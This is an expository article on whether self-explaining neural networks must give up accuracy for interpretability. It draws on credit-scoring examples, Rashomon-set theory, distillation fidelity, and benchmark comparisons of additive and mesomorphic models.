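# Trade-offs between interpretability and accuracy in self-explaining neural networks

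## What is a self-explaining network, and what might it trade away?

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. Large networks have billions of weights, and a person who read them all would still not know why a given input led to a given output. Researchers call such a network an opaque model, or black box. In a self-explaining neural network, the parts that a person reads as the explanation also compute the output. That constraint may make the network less accurate or more expensive to build, and researchers discuss this loss as a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

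The trade-off matters in lending because lenders must give applicants a clear reason for a refusal. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data for a public contest in explainable machine learning. The data cover about 10,000 applications by homeowners for a line of credit, each with 23 features, such as the number of months since the applicant's oldest account opened. The task is to predict whether the applicant fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

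A lender with an opaque model can add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, alter the inputs, record how the output changes, and use this to estimate how much each feature mattered. The estimate can differ from what the model computes. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes credit-score notices that list a customer's low credit use as a strength and having fewer than five open accounts as a weakness, so the customer cannot tell whether to open more accounts. An explanation that doesn't match the model everywhere will sometimes be incorrect, as the team argued in its earlier contest paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). Cynthia Rudin, a member of the team, has built a general case for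 readable models on that point.

The team's own entry was a self-explaining model. It sorts the 23 features into ten groups, or subscales, such as delinquency and length of credit history. Each subscale produces its own probability of default from the one to four features in its group, and the model combines the ten probabilities r₁ to r₁₀:

r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

Here r is the predicted probability of default, b is a constant, each α is a nonnegative weight, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula has the structure of a small two-layer neural network, but every unit in the middle layer has a name and depends on only a few features.

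The term "self-explaining" comes from *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola build interpretability into the network's structure and enforce it with penalties during training. They also want explanations that people can understand (explicitness), that reflect what the model relies on (faithfulness), and that are similar for similar inputs (stability). *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts later designs into five families, which explain by weights on features, transparent functions, named concepts (as in the concept bottleneck), comparisons with typical examples, or logical rules.

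### Does the readable part compute the output?

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that separates these designs from post-hoc explanations. The readable components must lie on the computation path, so that modifying them directly alters the output, whereas editing a post-hoc explanation leaves the prediction unchanged. The loan model passes this test. For one demonstration applicant, it predicts a 95.2% risk of default, and delinquency contributes 1.973 to the sum inside the brackets, more than any other subscale. Setting that contribution to zero lowers the predicted risk to about 73%.

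A model can be self-explaining in some parts and not in others. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) sorts inputs into groups, fits a linear formula to each group, and uses these formulas to compute predictions. Another component, the "explanatory gate", shows which features are associated with each group. In the basic version, a different mechanism does the sorting, so editing the gate would not change any prediction. The gate is therefore a post-hoc explanation, even though it comes with the model. Cheng and colleagues also tried a variant in which the gate does the sorting, and it performed about as well.

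Some self-explaining networks keep accuracy up with a side channel, an unlabelled path that carries information around the readable part. Editing the readable part still changes the output, but that part no longer fully explains it. Credit models that add a neural network to a readable formula have the same problem. *findr* (2026), a paper on such models, notes that if both components can represent the same signal, a coefficient in the formula may reflect an arbitrary division of that signal between them.

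*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) states a condition that rules out side channels. Once the readable variables C are known, no other input Xⱼ may add information about the output Y. In symbols, I(Y; Xⱼ | C) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The loan model meets this condition because anyone who has the ten subscale probabilities can work out the prediction without the 23 features.

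### Three costs under one name

The word "trade-off" mixes three costs, and a design can incur one without the others.

A self-explaining network may lose accuracy, meaning that its outputs match the truth less well. In lending, the evidence is mixed. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers in which ensembles, which pool the outputs of many models, gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC measures how well a model ranks applicants by risk. On the FICO data, by contrast, Chen and colleagues measured 73.8% accuracy for their readable model and 73.1% for the best of their ordinary neural networks. Both models used features that the team had cut into informative intervals. The same neural network reached 68.4% on the raw features, so preparing the data mattered more here than choosing between a readable and an opaque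 model.

A readable model that has to copy an opaque one can lose fidelity. Fidelity is how often the copy gives the same output as the original, whether or not that output is right. For example, a bank that has spent years validating an opaque model may want a readable version that makes the same decisions.

The resource trade-off is the extra computing, labelling or design work that a readable model needs to reach a given accuracy, which a table comparing only accuracies leaves out. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. They need 100 to 1,000 times more computing, in training and in use, than ordinary models of comparable capability. Designs that rely on named concepts may need people to label examples of each concept. For the loan model, the team used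 its knowledge of credit data to sort the features into subscales.

### Agreement and accuracy in 1,000 cases

Suppose an opaque model sorts 1,000 past applicants into likely repayers and likely defaulters, and gets 900 right. A readable copy gives the same answer for 950 of the 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 95%. On each of the other 50, exactly one model is right, because only two answers are possible. If the original is right on all 50, the copy gets 850 right overall. If the original is wrong on all 50, the copy gets 950. The copy's accuracy therefore lies between 85% and 95%, at most 5 points from the original's. In general, the accuracies of any two models cannot differ by more than the share of cases on which they disagree.

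Two models can be equally accurate without making the same predictions. If each classifies 900 of the 1,000 applicants correctly, they disagree on 200 − 2s applicants, where s is the number of errors they share. Because s can't be worked out from their accuracy, the number of disagreements could range from 0, if they make the same 100 errors, to 200, if they have no errors in common.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove that if the best model has error rate R, a competitor whose error rate is at most ε higher can disagree with it on at most a fraction 2R + ε of cases. They point out that a refused applicant may get contradictory explanations from two equally good models. On a well-known dataset about reoffending in the United States, they found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one contradicted its predictions for over 17% of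 people.

Disagreement is often milder than that. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 similarly accurate scoring models from Catalan prison records. Two models drawn at random from the set gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, well above the worst case. The two studies measure different things, since Marx and colleagues searched for the competing model that disagreed most, while Singh and Castillo averaged over a set. The Catalan models agreed on most people even though they weighted the features quite differently. High fidelity therefore does not establish faithfulness, because a readable copy can match an opaque model's answers but reach them in a different way.

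A fidelity figure also needs a baseline, because accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, point out that two unrelated models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of cases. As a control, they make a second copy from a different original, using the same procedure, and compare both copies with the first original. If both agree with it equally often, the agreement comes from general competence rather than copying.

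### Distillation, experts, routers and modes

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible answer. Even the small probabilities carry information. For example, a teacher may give a photograph of a BMW very little chance of showing a garbage truck, but still a far higher chance than of showing a carrot. A setting called temperature flattens the probabilities during training so that such differences count for more. On handwritten digits, a large teacher made 67 test errors, and a smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way but 74 when it also learned to match the teacher. Based on the error counts alone, the teacher and this student could have disagreed on anywhere from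 7 to 141 images.

Distillation often improves the student without making it a close copy of the teacher. Stanton and colleagues got over 99% agreement between student and teacher with a small digit-reading network. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, agreement was much lower, even though the student had the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle have matched it perfectly. With little distillation data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which can only happen if the two disagree on some inputs. Newer work gives no reason to treat student accuracy as a substitute for fidelity. In the experiments in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), fidelity was always below 100%, although on small datasets higher fidelity went with larger gains from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge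 Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the student's agreement with the teacher and its performance.

An expert is one of several sub-models, each handling only some of the inputs. One expert might score applicants with short credit histories, while another scores those with long ones. Each can be a plain weighted sum that a loan officer can read, even where a single sum for all applicants would be too crude.

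The router, also called a gate or selector, determines which expert handles an input x. It can pick one expert, or it can give each expert k a share πₖ(x) and predict the weighted sum of their outputs, Σₖ πₖ(x)eₖ(x). When many experts have similar shares, no single formula explains the result. Cheng and colleagues stress that the router can also do much of the predicting itself. In the extreme case, it sends every applicant likely to default to an expert that always answers "refuse", and everyone else to an expert that always answers "approve". Both experts are easy to read, but neither explains why an applicant was refused or approved, because the router made that decision.

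A mode, which some papers, including *REALM*, call a "regime", is a region of the inputs in which one simple rule applies. A person can check a mode such as "credit history under two years". But if the router uses a complicated computation to draw the boundaries between modes, a person can read the rule that applies without being able to tell why it applies. In an idealised analysis, Cheng and colleagues find that more modes let simple rules approximate a network better but can make the assignment of inputs to modes less stable, so a small change in an applicant's data may change which rule applies.

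### Measures of accuracy

A classifier's accuracy, in the narrow sense, is the share of cases it gets right. For a loan model, this depends on where the lender sets the cutoff between approval and refusal. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cutoff. It is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Chen and colleagues' loan model scores 0.806. A "point" of AUC is 0.01 and is not equivalent to a point of accuracy.

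Root-mean-square error suits predictions of a quantity, such as the amount a lender will lose. It is the square root of the average squared error. Errors of $1,000, $1,000 and $4,000 give a root-mean-square error of about $2,400, more than their average of $2,000, because squaring gives large errors extra weight.

Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, averaged over cases. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues measure a language model's capability by this loss on predicting the next piece of text. Distillation uses the same formula with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct answer. This measures how closely the student copies the teacher more precisely than fidelity based on top answers, which counts a teacher's 51% risk and a student's 99% risk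 as agreement. Lower is better for both cross-entropy and root-mean-square error.

### Why "interpretable" has no single measure

There are no comparable figures for readability. Barbiero and colleagues observe that the field has not agreed on a definition of interpretability. They propose that a model is interpretable to a user if the user, starting from the same inputs in human terms, reaches the same results as the model. By this definition, interpretability depends on the user and comes in degrees. Checking it directly is impractical because, even if each of the 23 loan features took only two values, the user and the model would have to match on more than 8 million combinations.

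Researchers use stand-ins for interpretability, the simplest of which is the number of terms in the model. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, count input features. They report that readable loan-default models with only 10 features, a reduction of 88.5%, perform comparably to an opaque benchmark. For language models, a common stand-in is the size of a circuit, the small part of a network that is sufficient for one behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues counted the connections in each circuit and found that circuits were roughly 16 times smaller in their sparse models than in ordinary models with the same loss. They call circuit size "only a proxy", and spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits to confirm that a person could follow it. Gao, Meng and colleagues doubt that such structural counts reliably track human understanding,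 since a unit with few connections can still mix several meanings. Human ratings measure understanding more directly, but they cost more to collect and vary with the raters. For example, a credit analyst and a first-time borrower may disagree about whether ten subscales make a decision clear.

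## Must a readable model be less accurate?

Researchers have often assumed that a readable model must be less accurate than an opaque one. The argument is that readable models are a subset of all the models that training could produce, so the most accurate readable model can at best match the most accurate model overall.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, put this argument in mathematical form without defining readability. They start with a set H of possible classifiers and assume that someone can judge each one readable or not without looking at the training data. The readable ones form a subset H_I. The risk of a classifier is the probability that it gets a new case wrong, and R*(H) is the lowest risk of any classifier in H. Because H contains everything in H_I,

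R*(H) ≤ R*(H_I)

The inequality is correct, but it applies only if the larger set contains the readable models. When a bank compares decision trees with small neural networks, neither set contains the other, so the more accurate model could come from either. The two sides can also be equal, because one function often has several forms. If a readable form gives the same answers as an unreadable one, choosing the readable form does not reduce accuracy.

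A more serious problem is that the inequality compares the best models that exist, while a bank has only the model it could learn from its own past applicants.

### Learning from limited data

Dziugaite and colleagues split the risk of a learned model into two parts. Approximation error is the risk of the best model in the set. Estimation error is the extra risk that comes from choosing a model on the basis of a limited sample:

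R(learned model) = R*(H) + [R(learned model) − R*(H)]

Requiring a model to be readable can reduce estimation error, because a learner with fewer models to choose from has fewer chances to pick one that fits noise in the sample. The requirement cannot reduce approximation error. The invented figures below assume that estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples.

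| Model | Training examples | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 1,000 | 10% | 6% | 16% |
| Readable | 1,000 | 12% | 2% | 14% |
| Opaque | 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Readable | 1,000,000 | 12% | 0.1% | 12.1% |

With 1,000 examples the readable model is 2 points more accurate, and with a million it is about 2 points less accurate.

The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the set of models is. A standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the models in a set can label in every possible way. If a learner minimises its errors on m training examples, its estimation error is at most on the order of √(d/m). A subset never has a larger d than the whole set. But when m is far larger than d, estimation error is small for both sets, so restricting the set to readable models cannot reduce it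 enough to offset a higher approximation error. A smaller d also does not guarantee a smaller estimation error, because the bound is only an upper limit and some opaque models generalise much better than their d would suggest.

A readable model can also take more computing time to find than an equally accurate model that is hard to read. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of three conditions, each of which is a list of yes-or-no facts joined by "and". Dziugaite and colleagues point out that, even when such a rule fits the data perfectly, no algorithm can reliably find one in polynomial time unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. It is easy to find an equivalent rule that joins many clauses with "and", where each clause joins three facts with "or". With 20 facts, a learner has to consider up to 64,000 such clauses. It can do so quickly, but it needs more examples,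 and a person would struggle to read the result.

### When a sum cannot fit the data

Approximation error can be large even in a tiny problem. Suppose two switches control a stairway light, which is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this rule exclusive or, or XOR. Write 1 for up and 0 for down. An additive model gives each switch position its own score and predicts "on" when the total is positive:

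s(x₁, x₂) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂)

Whatever the scores are, s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0), because each side is the sum of all four scores and 2b. To classify every case correctly, the model would need both totals on the right side to be positive and neither total on the left to be positive, which would make the two sides unequal. An additive model can therefore classify at most three of the four cases correctly. The total x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 achieves this, failing only when both switches are up. If the four cases are equally common, an additive model's accuracy cannot exceed 75%, however much data it is trained on.

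One extra term, an interaction between the switches, repairs the model:

s(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5

The total is now 0.5 when exactly one switch is up and −0.5 otherwise. The formula is still short enough to read, so the earlier model lost 25 points of accuracy because it used a plain sum, not because it was readable.

Interactions become harder to read as their number grows. The 23 features in the FICO data form 253 pairs and 1,771 triples. If a light has ten switches and is on when an odd number of them are up, a formula of this kind needs a term that multiplies all ten inputs. Yet the rule fits in one short sentence because English has the word "odd". How much accuracy a readable model gives up therefore depends partly on the vocabulary its designer allows.

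### Many equally good models

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. So it matters how many accurate models a dataset allows. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Even so, Breiman thought that accuracy generally required complexity, and he graded decision trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction.

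Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that the trade-off is often a myth. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that if many different models are accurate, as Breiman observed, some of them are likely to be readable. Rudin also thinks that Breiman compared complex models with needlessly weak simple ones. In a linear model, for example, the predicted risk of reoffending has to change at a constant rate with age, whereas the real risk falls and then levels off. A sum of curves, one for each feature, can follow that shape and is still readable. Breiman's method for building decision trees, CART, used rules of thumb to choose splits instead of optimising the whole tree. Newer algorithms can find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes.

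Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), gave Breiman a counterexample at the time. On one dataset, Hoadley found that all models with 27 to 36 features did equally well on test data. His readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman dismissed this as an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm for noisy tabular data.

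Readability can also lead to better data. From 2007 Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using records from as early as the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum of features. The power company's engineers could understand the logistic regression models, and their comments helped Rudin's team fix problems in the dataset and refine the task. The subset argument leaves out this benefit because it treats the data as fixed.

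### When does a good simple model exist?

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, look for conditions under which a simple, accurate model must exist. They define the Rashomon set as all models f whose training loss L̂(f) is within a margin θ of the loss of the best model f̂:

L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ

The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that belong to this set. Suppose a class has 100,000 models, of which 1% are good and 526 are simple. If the simple models are a random sample, the chance that none of them is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the class were good, it would take 5,156 simple models to make that chance as low. Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial, since real simple models are not a random sample of complex ones.

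Their more realistic theorem has three conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model within a distance δ of it. The loss must be smooth, so that two models at distance δ differ in loss by at most Kδ for some constant K. And the Rashomon set must be large enough to contain balls of functions, where a ball is all the functions within a given distance of one function. The set then contains at least as many simple models as separate balls that fit inside it.

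The accuracy guarantee depends mainly on the first condition. If an accurate complex model has a simple neighbour at distance δ, the neighbour's loss is at most Kδ higher, whether or not there are many other good models. A large Rashomon set mainly adds more simple models to choose from. Anyone applying the theorem therefore still has to show that simple functions can approximate the complex ones that a task requires.

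Semenova and colleagues suggest that practitioners test indirectly for a large Rashomon set by running several standard algorithms on the dataset. If the algorithms do about equally well without overfitting, the set may be large, and a search for a readable model that is also accurate is more likely to succeed.

### Why noise favours simple models

Many datasets about people have large Rashomon sets. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) trace this to randomness in the outcomes. For example, two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes because one of them loses a job.

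Errors in the recorded outcomes make it harder to tell which of two models is more accurate, because they shrink the measured gap between the models and add random variation to each measurement. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of cases, and each recorded outcome has a 20% chance of being flipped. The model's measured error rate becomes 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%. On 400 test cases, the standard error, which is the typical random variation in that measurement, rises from 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points. A second model that is wrong on 8% of cases would have a measured error rate of 24.8%, so the gap between the two shrinks from 3 points to 1.8.

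Semenova and colleagues prove that noise of this kind increases the variance of the loss, and argue that this makes complex models generalise worse. When analysts see this on held-out data, they switch to a simpler class, in which a larger share of models are good (a higher Rashomon ratio). In experiments on four real datasets, adding noise led the standard selection procedure to choose shallower decision trees. Across 19 datasets, simpler classes had higher Rashomon ratios. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that, with noisy data, models of very different complexity can belong to the same Rashomon set.

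Noise makes a complex model's advantage harder to learn and measure, but it doesn't make a simple model better at the underlying task. More data can offset this difficulty. In the example above, about 3.7 times as many test cases would restore the original precision. There is therefore much more reason to expect no trade-off on a small noisy dataset than on a very large one.

### Do the conditions hold for images and language?

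Rudin does not extend the argument to every task. A label that records whether a photograph contains a chair is not random, and Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both vision and language.

Low noise also weakens the case for a simpler class in another way. Dziugaite and colleagues note that when the best model in a class makes almost no errors, the bound on the gap between training and test error can shrink in proportion to d/m, which is faster than √(d/m), where d measures the flexibility of the class and m is the number of examples. Suppose there are 100,000 examples, with d = 1,000 for an opaque class that contains a nearly perfect model and d = 100 for a readable class that doesn't. Leaving out constants, the bound is 1% for the opaque class and about 3% for the readable one, even though the readable class is a tenth as flexible.

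The approximation condition is also hard to meet for images. Semenova and colleagues (2019) cite a result about models that divide the input space into N fixed cells and give one answer per cell. With d input variables, the guaranteed error shrinks as N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many cells, which is 4 times as many with two variables and over 8 million times as many with 23. A photograph has thousands of pixels, so such a model would be too large to build or read. Another result avoids this problem by letting the cells take any shape, but then a person may not be able to tell which cell an input falls in.

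Neither problem proves that image models must be unreadable. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and its distances depend on the choice of inputs. A short formula that fails on raw pixels might succeed on a bird's wing colour and beak shape, if something else extracts those features accurately.

Language fits Rudin's distinction less neatly. A question with one right answer has a fixed label, but the next word in a text usually doesn't. After "She opened the", the writer might continue with "door", "letter" or many other words. This noise alone doesn't make simple models good at predicting text. Language models learn from so many examples that their estimation error can be small despite the randomness, and a class of models that cannot represent the patterns of language will still have a high approximation error.

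### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, claim that the trade-off is "an artefact of model design", even for language models. They define interpretability relative to a user who has a vocabulary of concepts and limited time to reason. Such a user can interpret a model if it meets three conditions:

- The model uses each concept in the same way as the user. If an apple gets bigger, its "size" score must go up.
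- The output depends only on the concepts. If all the concepts stay the same, so must the output.
- The model combines the concepts in a way that the user can follow, such as a weighted sum.

These conditions can cost accuracy, as the paper itself shows. Let Z be the input, Y the correct answer, C the concepts and Ŷ the prediction of the best formula that the user can follow. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

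where I is mutual information. The concepts come from the input, so they cannot carry more information about the answer than the input does. A restricted formula may also fail to use everything the concepts carry. If texture helps to identify apples but no concept describes texture, a model that meets all three conditions cannot use it.

Barbiero and colleagues recover the missing information with a residual, an opaque network r whose output they add to that of the readable formula F:

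f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z)

This is a side channel with two safeguards, isolation and consistency. Isolation blocks training signals from the residual to the readable part, so the readable part learns exactly what it would have learned alone. Consistency means that changing a concept by hand shifts the full model's score and the readable part's score by the same amount. Since r can be any network, the sum can represent anything that an opaque network can. The paper supports its main claim with this construction and with experiments, but it does not prove that readable models are as accurate as opaque ones.

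The experiments used very small language models trained on simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Barbiero and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model that predicted from concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and the version with both safeguards did best among the interpretable models. Switching off the residual raised that version's perplexity to about that of the concept-only model. The version with both safeguards had 6.0 million parameters and the ordinary model had 4.2 million, so the comparison does not control for size.

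With an unrestricted residual, changing a concept had about a third of the effect on the next token that it had in the concept-only model. The safeguards roughly doubled the effect seen with the unrestricted residual, so a user who adjusts a concept in this design can expect a more predictable response.

But the full model does not meet the paper's second condition. It can give different predictions for two apples with the same roundness and size if their textures differ, because the residual can still use texture. Suppose the readable part gives an object a score of +0.5 for "apple" and the residual adds −2. The model classifies the object as "not an apple", and the concepts don't explain why. Only the readable part meets all three conditions, but most of the gain in accuracy comes from the residual. The claim that the trade-off disappears therefore depends on calling the whole model interpretable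 because part of it is.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models*, a 2025 paper with the same lead author, shows that the answer depends heavily on how interpretability is defined. Its condition against side channels would also rule out the full model. But under the paper's general definition, Barbiero and colleagues write, any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and a translation into that user's terms. This definition is so broad that no trade-off is necessary, but a model can count as interpretable even if no actual person understands it.

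### Expressive power as the price

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) describe the trade-off as one between interpretability and expressivity, the range of functions a model can represent. They compare interpretability to description length, the amount of information needed to write a model down.

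Counting shows what a limit on length takes away. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) descriptions of k bits or less, so a strict limit excludes almost every function. The same limit also reduces the risk of overfitting. For a class of N models tested on n examples, a standard bound says that, with probability 1 − ε, no model's training error differs from its true error by more than

√((ln N + ln(2/ε)) / 2n)

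With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this bound is about 6 percentage points for models of up to 100 bits. For models of up to 10,000 bits it is about 59 points, which is too large to be a useful guarantee, although a particular long model may still generalise well.

A less expressive model is less accurate only if the task needs a function it cannot represent. Newton's law of gravity is short, and Gambhir and colleagues treat it as a standard example of an interpretable model. A weighted sum of 623 concepts was not enough to predict stories, and the residual supplied what was missing by adding a component that has no short description.

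## How accurate are networks built from readable sums and prototypes?

A weighted sum is easy to read but too rigid for many tasks. The self-explaining network that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018 keeps the sum and lets its weights change from one input to the next:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Each hᵢ(x) is a concept, a number indicating how strongly some quality is present in the input x. For tabular data the concepts can be the columns, while for images a network learns them. A second network computes the relevances θᵢ(x), which are the concepts' weights for that input. A person reads the k products θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), which add up exactly to the output.

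Suppose a loan model scores an applicant 0.8 for missed payments and 0.5 for length of credit history, with relevances of 1.5 and −1. Multiplying each score by its relevance and adding the results gives 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, which the logistic function turns into a 67% risk of default. The missed payments raised the risk and the long history lowered it. For an applicant with a smaller loan, the second network might give the same missed payments a relevance of 0.4.

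Letting the weights vary with the input makes the sum much more flexible. It can then fit the light with two switches, which no plain sum can, by giving the first switch a relevance of 1 when the second is down and −1 when the second is up.

### Why the relevances need a penalty

Letting the relevances vary with the input can make the explanation worthless. For any opaque network F and any feature x₁ that is never zero, setting θ₁(x) = F(x)/x₁ and every other relevance to zero makes the weighted sum equal F(x) for every input. If F gives an applicant a score of 0.7 and x₁ is 2, the explanation consists of one feature with a relevance of 0.35. This doesn't show how F reached the score, because all of F's computation is hidden inside θ₁. Ji and colleagues warn that, without explicit constraints, such relevances may depend on complicated interactions between features and give unstable explanations.

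Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty during training. When the concepts are the features themselves, it is

λ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the relevances stay constant near x, the two lists are equal and the penalty is zero.

For example, a network could write f(x) = x² as θ(x)·x, with θ(x) = x. At x = 3 the relevance is 3, so a reader would expect raising x by 0.1 to add 0.3 to the output. It adds 0.61, because the slope there is 6. The slope and the relevance differ by 3, so the penalty at this point is 3λ. A large λ would push the network towards a straight line, which is easier to interpret but fits the curve badly. In this design, λ largely controls the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

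A model with zero penalty can still be complex. Many deep networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network applies one linear formula in each region of its inputs, and if it has no constant terms, its output is exactly the slope times the input. It incurs no penalty except at the boundaries between regions, even if it has millions of them. The penalty makes an explanation reliable for small changes to one applicant's data, but it doesn't show why that applicant got those weights.

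### Deep networks that write linear models

A mesomorphic network takes the idea further, with a deep network that writes a separate linear model for each case. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2024), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, use a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another model. It takes in a case with M features and produces

f(x) = w₀(x) + w₁(x)x₁ + … + w_M(x)x_M

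A person reads the contribution of each feature, wₘ(x)xₘ. Training penalises large weights but has no term that keeps the weights similar for similar cases. Kadra and colleagues report that the network still learns similar weights for such cases. In their test on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, the linear model produced for one point correctly classified 84% of its neighbours when these were the 10 nearest points from each crescent, and 77% when they were the 200 nearest from each.

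The most informative accuracy comparison for the mesomorphic network is with TabResNet, an opaque network with almost the same architecture. Kadra and colleagues used 35 classification datasets with between 690 and 539,383 rows, and allowed each method up to 100 tuning trials or one day. On the 33 datasets where both networks have tuned scores, TabResNet's average AUC is 0.1 points higher. It leads on 16 of them and the mesomorphic network leads on 9. CatBoost, an opaque model that adds up many decision trees, leads the mesomorphic network by 0.7 points on average and by 4.4 points on three of the datasets. Neither difference in ranking was statistically significant.

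The small loss makes sense because the design barely restricts the network. The deep network also produces the constant w₀(x), which could in principle make up the whole prediction, as θ₁ did above. The design may instead make the explanations less accurate. In tests on artificial data, Kadra and colleagues measured how closely each feature's stated importance tracked its actual effect, with 1 as a perfect score. The mesomorphic network scored 0.99 when the data followed a linear rule and 0.62 when they followed a nonlinear one. On the nonlinear data, a version of the post-hoc method SHAP scored 0.97 when explaining TabResNet. The displayed weights can therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if a feature changed, even when the network computes its output from them.

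The mesomorphic network needs little extra computing. Its median training time was 192 seconds, against 252 for TabResNet, and prediction took about as long.

### One curve for each feature

Neural additive models restrict the network much more. Each feature xᵢ has its own small network fᵢ, which sees no other feature:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

A person can plot each fᵢ as a curve, and the same curves apply to every input. If the curve for credit history falls by 0.4 between two and five years, having five years of history instead of two lowers the score by 0.4 for every applicant. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, by Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), explains that this design suits tables because their columns have no natural order. Treating the columns separately therefore discards no spatial pattern, whereas treating the pixels of an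 image separately would. But the model cannot represent interactions between features.

Kadra and colleagues also tested neural additive models. The table gives the AUC of five methods on six of their datasets.

| Task | Logistic regression | Neural additive | Mesomorphic | TabResNet | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit risk | 0.852 | 0.717 | 0.863 | 0.844 | 0.826 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.901 | 0.874 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.930 |
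| Flight delays | 0.678 | 0.588 | 0.680 | 0.693 | 0.724 |
| Particle collisions | 0.681 | 0.583 | 0.817 | 0.817 | 0.808 |
| Truck brake-system failures | 0.986 | 0.558 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| "Guillermo" (anonymised data) | 0.725 | 0.618 | 0.868 | 0.871 | 0.912 |

The additive form cannot be the main reason the neural additive models look so inaccurate. Logistic regression is also additive, with straight lines in place of curves, so a well-trained neural additive model should be able to do about as well. Yet the neural additive model scores lower on 18 of the 21 datasets for which Kadra and colleagues list both. Its scores are identical in their tuned and untuned results, which suggests that they tuned the other methods and left this one at its default settings. Leaving out interactions does reduce accuracy on the particle-collision data, where logistic regression, which they tuned, trails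 both deep networks by almost 14 points.

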